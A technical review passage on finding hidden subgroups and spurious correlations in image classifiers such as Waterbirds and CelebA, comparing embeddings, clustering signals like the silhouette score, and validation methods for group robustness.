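On Waterbirds, with a ResNet-18 and ten concepts per class, the concepts that scored above 0.55 consistently depicted backgrounds. Automatic labels for the top patches included "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds. Removing these concepts from the activations, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%.

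CelebA was harder. The top-scoring concepts seemed to represent hair shape and length, and their correlation with gender averaged only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for other concepts. Vitry and colleagues explain that gender shows in many parts of a face, so a patch-based method can't capture it as a single concept. Removing the selected concepts still raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. The random control averaged 45.4% but varied so much that the comparison is inconclusive.

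The classifier may be using long hair as a sign of blondness, although the label researchers recorded was gender. Clusters based on hair length would then match the gender labels poorly but describe the classifier's behaviour well. Benchmarks can therefore count a cluster as wrong even when it is relevant to the classifier's errors.

Vitry and colleagues don't group images for retraining, but one could do so by clustering images only by the amounts of their high-scoring concepts. This would help both when other attributes outweigh the relevant one and when clusters are irrelevant. It would require enough mistakes on held-out data to score the concepts, and an attribute that is visible in an image patch.

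### Naming the criterion in words

Someone who knows which attribute the clusters should reflect can describe it to a vision-language model. PPA's projection would work in reverse for this. One would fill *Z* with phrases for different settings, such as "at sea" and "in a forest", keep only the part of each image embedding along those directions, and cluster the result. An attribute that had little influence on the full embedding could then determine the clusters, provided that CLIP encodes it and the phrases' embeddings align with it.

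The user has already guessed that the setting matters, so this isn't quite discovery. The clusters could still show which settings occur and which ones the classifier fails on, including some the user didn't expect. Trying many criteria and checking each for differences in accuracy is closer to discovery, but it can find only groups that differ on one of the listed criteria.

A less demanding option is to name what the task is about. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use the superclass, a broader category that includes all the classes. For waterbirds and landbirds, it is "bird". Their method, SupER, divides an image's features into a part that is relevant to the superclass and a part that isn't:

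1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, produces features that should vary independently of one another.
2. CLIP provides a map of the pixels that make the image match "a bird".
3. One classifier predicts the class from the first part of the features, and training pushes it to use the pixels in that map.
4. A second classifier predicts the class from the rest of the features, and training pushes it to use the other pixels.

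Liu and colleagues make the second map by subtracting the bird map from an all-ones matrix, because CLIP handles phrases with "not" poorly. They argue that "bird" is a safer prompt than "waterbird", since it applies to every image and can't favour either class.

SupER discards the irrelevant part at test time and never clusters it, but that part would be a natural place to look for hidden groups. It should contain the background without anyone having named it, and training it to predict the class favours attributes that could serve as shortcuts. Clustering it would address both outweighed attributes and irrelevant clusters, as long as the hidden attribute lies outside the object. It would miss a rare species of waterbird, because species belongs to the relevant part.

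Camera traces are difficult for any method that relies on words, because few people would list JPEG compression as a criterion. Separating the bird from the background wouldn't isolate compression either, because it affects the pixels of both.

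## How to compare and choose embeddings without group labels

The CelebA benchmark has gender labels, so a researcher can cluster it in several embeddings and check which clusters match gender. Someone who needs to infer groups lacks such labels and has to choose an embedding using only the images, the class labels and the classifier's predictions.

### The silhouette score

GEORGE chooses between representations with the silhouette score. For an image *i*, let *a(i)* be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and *b(i)* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

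$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

A score near 1 means the image is well inside its cluster, a score of 0 means it is on the border between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster. Sohoni and colleagues average the scores within each cluster and then average those means across clusters, so small clusters count as much as large ones.

On CelebA, this procedure would have selected the wrong embedding. BiT's clusters led to far higher worst-group accuracy than the task-trained ones, but their silhouette score was much lower, as it was on every dataset. Sohoni and colleagues call the score a serviceable heuristic with several flaws and leave a better way of choosing between representations to future work.

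The number of dimensions is probably part of the explanation. BiT's features were clustered in 2,048 dimensions, while GEORGE had reduced the task-trained features on CelebA to a single number. In one dimension, two equal clusters whose centres are six standard deviations apart have a silhouette score of about 0.8. Adding the same amount of noise in each of 2,047 further dimensions lowers the score to about 0.004, although a boundary halfway between the centres still sorts 99.9% of the points correctly. In *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, Wang and Ye (2024) describe how, under suitable conditions, distances between points become almost equal as dimensions are added, and the score tends to zero. Real embeddings concentrate their variation in fewer directions, so the drop should be smaller, but it would still lower BiT's score.

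Reducing every embedding to the same number of dimensions removes this handicap but doesn't make the scores comparable. Wang and Ye prove that even if the score ranks clusterings correctly within each of two embeddings, it may rank them wrongly when each is scored in its own embedding. For example, a network whose clusters are far apart but have a few misplaced images at the borders can score higher than one whose clusters are closer together but entirely correct.

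*An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) also offers evidence in favour of the silhouette score. The study clustered 26 image datasets using encoders pretrained only on ImageNet. The score correlated strongly with how well the clusters matched the true labels, especially when it was computed on embeddings reduced with UMAP. But those labels were each dataset's own categories, such as bird species, types of aircraft or, for CelebA, the identities of 1,000 celebrities. A silhouette score gives no basis for choosing between clusters of identities and clusters of men and women, and a hair-colour classifier needs the clusters of men and women.

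The silhouette score can be higher for compact clusters than for relevant ones. In the example of waterbirds at the corners of a rectangle, 5% of the birds are on land, and changing the background moves the embedding twice as far as changing the direction the bird faces. Splitting the birds by direction scores 0.87, while splitting them by background scores 0.76. Four clusters would score higher than either split and would separate the backgrounds, but a real embedding has many more irrelevant attributes than this example's one. The score measures how compact and well separated the clusters are, without taking the classifier into account.

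### Accuracy differences between clusters

A more relevant signal is how much the ordinary classifier's accuracy varies across the clusters. If its accuracy is 40% on one of the clusters from the first embedding but close to average on every cluster from the second, the first embedding separates examples by something that affects this classifier's accuracy. On CelebA, using this signal would have led to choosing BiT. The table gives accuracy in percent, from Sohoni and colleagues.

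| Classifier | Source of the clusters | Worst cluster | Worst true group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Task-trained | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary | BiT | 33.9 | 40.3 |
| GEORGE | Task-trained | 70.8 | 53.7 |
| GEORGE with BiT | BiT | 83.3 | 87.3 |

The first two rows use the same ordinary classifier, and BiT's clusters reveal a much larger failure. But this is one comparison on one dataset, and the signal is easy to inflate.

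Small clusters inflate the gap by chance. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on every kind of image, and the images are split at random into 36 clusters of 20. In about four cases out of five, the worst cluster will have an accuracy of 75% or lower. The gap should therefore be compared with the gap for random clusters of the same sizes, preferably on images not used for clustering. Bissoto and colleagues fitted their clusters on validation images and then assigned separate test images to them.

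Using the predictions to form the clusters also inflates the gap. At the extreme, a cluster that consists of all the mistakes has an accuracy of zero and says nothing about why the classifier made them. *AIA²* (2026), a method that uses a text encoder, argues for combining both kinds of information, because embeddings alone ignore the model's behaviour and predictions alone put unrelated inputs together. It appends the prediction vector, multiplied by a factor α, to the embedding. The squared distance between two examples is then

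$$\|z_i-z_j\|^2+\alpha^2\,\|p_i-p_j\|^2$$

where *z* is the embedding and *p* the prediction. This doesn't remove the problem of choice, because someone still has to set α. The silhouette score would be a poor guide, since confident predictions already lie near a few points, and a large α would produce very compact clusters that merely repeat them. The accuracy gap would favour a large α for much the same reason.

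A real gap may also be impossible to close, as with the biopsied skin lesions, and mislabelled images produce a gap too. Li and colleagues, who developed CAPRA, similarly criticise methods that discover groups from features because the groups may be real but have little connection to the retraining that follows.

The true groups in a benchmark aren't always the right standard either. On the digits, GEORGE's worst cluster had lower accuracy (92.3%) than the worst true group (93.9%). Sohoni and colleagues traced this to a small cluster of sevens written with a bar through the stem, on which accuracy was below 90%. The benchmark has no label for crossed sevens, so finding them would not improve an embedding's measured recall or precision.

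### Agreement between runs and between embeddings

Clusters that appear in every run are less likely to be due to a particular random start. GEORGE split the sevens into two styles in 60% of its runs. A cluster that appeared in only one of ten runs would be less trustworthy.

But clustering by an irrelevant attribute can be perfectly stable. In the rectangle example, k-means would sort the birds by the direction they face every time. Comparing stability across embeddings also puts task-trained models at a disadvantage, because their features change with each training run. A frozen CLIP gives the same features every time, so only the clustering can vary. Using a single trained copy of the classifier and repeating the clustering on random subsets of the images would test every embedding in the same way.

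Agreement between different embeddings is less likely to be accidental, and Wang and Ye base a selection method on it. They score every candidate clustering in every embedding, look for embeddings that rank the clusterings similarly, and combine the scores from those embeddings. This avoids the problem with comparing silhouettes directly, because no clustering is scored only in the embedding that produced it.

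According to their theory, embeddings in which the score is reliable should tend to agree, but by the same argument, two equally unreliable embeddings can agree too. If each ranks only 20% of pairs of clusterings correctly, and their errors are independent, they still agree on 68% of pairs, mostly because both are wrong. Two vision-language models that both encode camera type could easily be in this position. If only the classifier's own features encode a shortcut, as with the JPEG settings in the ImageNet experiment, the embedding to trust would be the one that disagrees with the rest.

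### When the same groups propose and judge

Accuracy on the worst inferred group is a circular test of whether retraining a classifier on those groups worked. If the embedding missed the hidden attribute, neither the retraining nor the evaluation will account for it.

Suppose a classifier is 98% accurate on waterbirds on water and 60% accurate on the 5% on land. Clusters that match the backgrounds give a worst-cluster accuracy of 60%, while random clusters give about 96%, the average for the class. Now suppose that retraining with the background clusters raises accuracy on land to 85%, while retraining with the random ones changes nothing. If each embedding is judged by the retrained classifier's worst-cluster accuracy on its own clusters, the useless embedding scores 96% and the good one 85%. The ordinary classifier's accuracy gap ranks them the other way, because a good embedding should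 produce clusters on which that classifier does poorly.

Accuracy on inferred groups can also understate an improvement. On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised accuracy on the true worst group by 13 points, but accuracy on the worst cluster it inferred rose by only 1.5 points, from 76.8% to 78.3%.

Within a single method, circular validation often works reasonably well. Sohoni and colleagues found that worst-cluster accuracy usually tracked true worst-group accuracy closely during training, except on CelebA with the task-trained clusters. The most thorough recent test comes from Garg and colleagues. Their neural classification tree trains a network briefly, splits each class into the images it got right and those it got wrong, and then trains a separate output for each part. They choose its settings, its depth and its stopping point by the lowest validation accuracy over the inferred groups. They also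 measured the rank correlation between this accuracy and true worst-group accuracy over the course of training:

| Dataset | Rank correlation | Lowest accuracy, inferred groups (validation) | Lowest accuracy, true groups (test) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 70.2 | 86.1 |
| Coloured digits | 0.90 | 79.2 | 72.3 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 82.1 | 87.8 |
| Skin lesions | 0.71 | – | – |
| Digits with few eights | 0.43 | 78.1 | 94.4 |

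(The accuracies, in percent, are from the second stage of training. For the skin lesions, the paper uses AUROC instead.)

The correlation is weakest for the rare subclass. Garg and colleagues explain that the first network already classifies many of the eights correctly, so its mistakes don't represent them well. The accuracies themselves are off by up to 16 points in one direction and 7 in the other, so they can't be used to compare methods that infer different groups. The correlations also come from successive versions of one model. They show that inferred groups can help decide when to stop training, but not whether they can help choose between CLIP and a task-trained network.

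Sampling noise limits the check further. With ten minority images, one changed prediction moves the group's accuracy by 10 points. Garg and colleagues allow for this noise by letting the score fall by up to 1.96 standard errors before they reject a deeper tree, which is 11 points for a group of 50 images with 80% accuracy. Delzer and Bender point out that standard benchmarks make selection look easier than it is, because their validation sets often contain plenty of minority images. When they kept the training correlation in their own validation sets, they found that choosing models and settings became unreliable in general, not only with inferred groups.

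Validation works somewhat better when the groups come from a model separate from the classifier. uLA's validation score did better with a frozen self-supervised encoder than with a proxy trained on class labels, although the encoder's groups still miss whatever the encoder doesn't capture. A stricter option, adapted from Wang and Ye's idea, would be to evaluate every retrained classifier on the clusters from every embedding and compare the classifiers' lowest scores. In the example above, the classifier retrained on random clusters would then score 60%, because its lowest score would come from the good clusters. This method would still miss an attribute that no embedding captures.

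Only some true labels can fully break the circularity. Sohoni and colleagues suggest using a small labelled validation set, if one is available, to choose between clusterings. People could often make one after looking through a cluster to see what to label. If they suspect that the background matters, for example, they could label the backgrounds of 200 random waterbirds. About ten should be on land, enough to tell a cluster that contains most of them from one that contains almost none.

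### Why published results are hard to combine

If no label-free signal is reliable, past experiments are hard to rely on too. Clustering task-trained features has given final accuracies on CelebA from 54% to 89%, so the papers evidently differ mainly in things other than the embedding.

First, the measures differ. Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE beats GEORGE on Waterbirds by up to about 65 points in precision-at-10, but CB-SLICE clusters only the images that the classifier gets wrong. In the example where 72% of a biased classifier's mistakes are minority images, ten mistakes drawn at random would score about 0.7. GEORGE has to find the same images among all the correctly classified ones, and its clusters would score better on a measure based on recall.

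Papers that share a benchmark may still run different tests. Yu and colleagues used the 886 Domino test settings that are publicly available, but kept only the group on which the classifier did worst in each, because they had found that the classifier did better on some of the supposedly difficult groups than it did overall.

The retraining step can affect worst-group accuracy more than the embedding and clustering steps before it. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) trained a network on 70% of the Waterbirds training images, then ran group DRO on the other 30% with true group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% when they retrained only the last layer and 79.8% when they retrained the whole network. This 10-point difference, with true labels in both runs, is as large as many that papers attribute to better clusters.

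GEORGE's results on Waterbirds showed that access to true groups during tuning matters about as much. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses true group labels to select the final version of every method, including methods designed to work without them. That makes its comparison even-handed, but its figures show what someone with labels could achieve. Garg and colleagues mark which methods use labels at which stage, but their table combines figures copied from earlier papers with new runs. For the skin lesions and the rare digit, they tuned several competing methods with an automated search but used GEORGE's results from 2020.

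Backbones also differ, from small convolutional networks to ResNet-50s, and so does their pretraining. Large pretrained models may already have been trained on the test images. Lowe and colleagues left DINOv2 out of their study because its training collection covers the domains of all the common evaluation datasets, so they couldn't test it on unfamiliar kinds of data. A collection can cover a domain without containing the test images themselves, and it remains unclear whether CLIP or BiT trained on the CelebA portraits or the photographs behind Waterbirds. Celebrity portraits are common on the web, often with captions that name the person, so some exposure seems likely for CLIP. That exposure would probably make gender and identity more prominent in the embedding than an equally important attribute in a hospital's private images.

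### Features for clustering and features for classifying

An embedding can serve as input to the final classifier or to clustering, and one that works well for one use may not work well for the other. The classifier needs features from which a linear layer can predict the class in every group, whereas clustering needs features in which the hidden attribute is the main source of variation.

The features of an ordinary, biased classifier are good for the first job. Nguyen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the usual way on 70% of the Waterbirds training set, then froze it and retrained its last layer on the rest, using group DRO with the true groups. Worst-group accuracy was about 90%, compared with 69.8% for ordinary training. Features from a network trained with group DRO throughout did slightly worse after the same retraining (88.6%). The biased network had represented the birds well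 enough, but its last layer put too much weight on the background.

A network can therefore serve both purposes. If the background moves the embedding three times as far as the bird does, k-means finds the background easily, and a linear layer can still ignore it. Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the last layer of earlier versions of the network. Retraining raised one version's worst-group accuracy from 13.5% on the validation images to 85.5% on the test images. The version with the best average accuracy went from 55.6% to 89.6%. Although the two versions relied on the background to very different degrees, their features were almost equally good for classification.

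Nguyen and colleagues recommend using average validation accuracy to choose features for the final classifier, which is sensible. Using it to choose features for clustering may be counterproductive, since FACTS and SPARE got their clusters from networks that heavy regularisation or short training had kept from becoming good classifiers. An embedding that ignored the background completely would be ideal for classifying birds, but clustering it would not separate groups that differ only in background.

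The experiments also give a reason to cluster held-out images rather than images the network trained on. The network classified all of its training images correctly, including 38 waterbirds on land, but only 8 of the 18 waterbirds on land that Nguyen and colleagues had held out. When they retrained the last layer on the same images used to learn the features, worst-group accuracy reached only 75.2%. In a t-SNE plot of the features, the minority groups were better separated from the majority among held-out images than among training images. But the plot is coloured by true group, and nobody ran a clustering algorithm on it, so it is still a guess that held-out images would cluster better.

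### A comparison that would isolate the embedding

A fair test would change only the embedding and keep the same images to be clustered, number of dimensions, clustering algorithm, number of clusters, retraining method, and starting weights for the final classifier. uLA changed those starting weights along with the groups. Since one clustering algorithm may suit a particular embedding, the test should be repeated with several algorithms and all the results reported, not just the best one for each embedding.

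The choice of embeddings should separate the effect of pretraining from that of training on the task. With one architecture, that takes at least four networks:

- a classifier trained on the task from random weights;
- a large pretrained encoder, frozen;
- the same encoder after fine-tuning on the task;
- a self-supervised encoder trained only on the task's images.

Comparing the frozen encoder with its fine-tuned version would show what the task labels add or remove. The effect may depend on the data. Lowe and colleagues compared self-supervised encoders before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels, and found that fine-tuning improved the clusters for images similar to ImageNet but worsened them for very different images.

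The hidden groups should include Domino's three kinds (rare, correlated and mislabelled), but correlated groups need splitting further because embeddings fail on different ones for different reasons.

| Hidden attribute or group | Example | Likely difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large and visible | Background | Other attributes may outweigh it |
| Small and visible | Chest drain | A generic encoder may drop it |
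| Invisible | JPEG setting | Few people would think to name it |
| Rare subclass | Digit eight | No shortcut makes it stand out |
| Mislabelled subclass | Canoes labelled "not a boat" | Training on the labels distorts the features |
| None | Background unrelated to the class | Any group found is a false alarm |

Each correlated case needs several minority shares, for example from 0.5% to 20%, because rarity strongly affects k-means. Composite images made after the encoders finished training would reduce the risk that the encoders have already seen the test images, although the original photographs should be new too.

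The results for each embedding should include the accuracy of a linear probe for the attribute, to show whether the embedding lacks the attribute or encodes it less strongly than other features. They should also include precision and recall for the best cluster, alongside those for random clusters of the same sizes. Retraining with random clusters, with the class labels alone and with the true groups would then show how much of any gain depends on the groups. The results should give accuracy for every group, not only the worst. On the images that Nguyen and colleagues used for retraining, accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 99.6% to 88.2%, which made this majority group the worst.

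The main results should not use the true groups for any tuning, though a second set of results with such tuning would make comparison with older papers easier. The study should also record the silhouette score, the accuracy gap and the agreement between embeddings in every setting. This would make it possible to count how often choosing an embedding by each signal leads to the best classifier. That count can't be derived from the silhouette correlations of Lowe and colleagues or the training-time correlations of Garg and colleagues.
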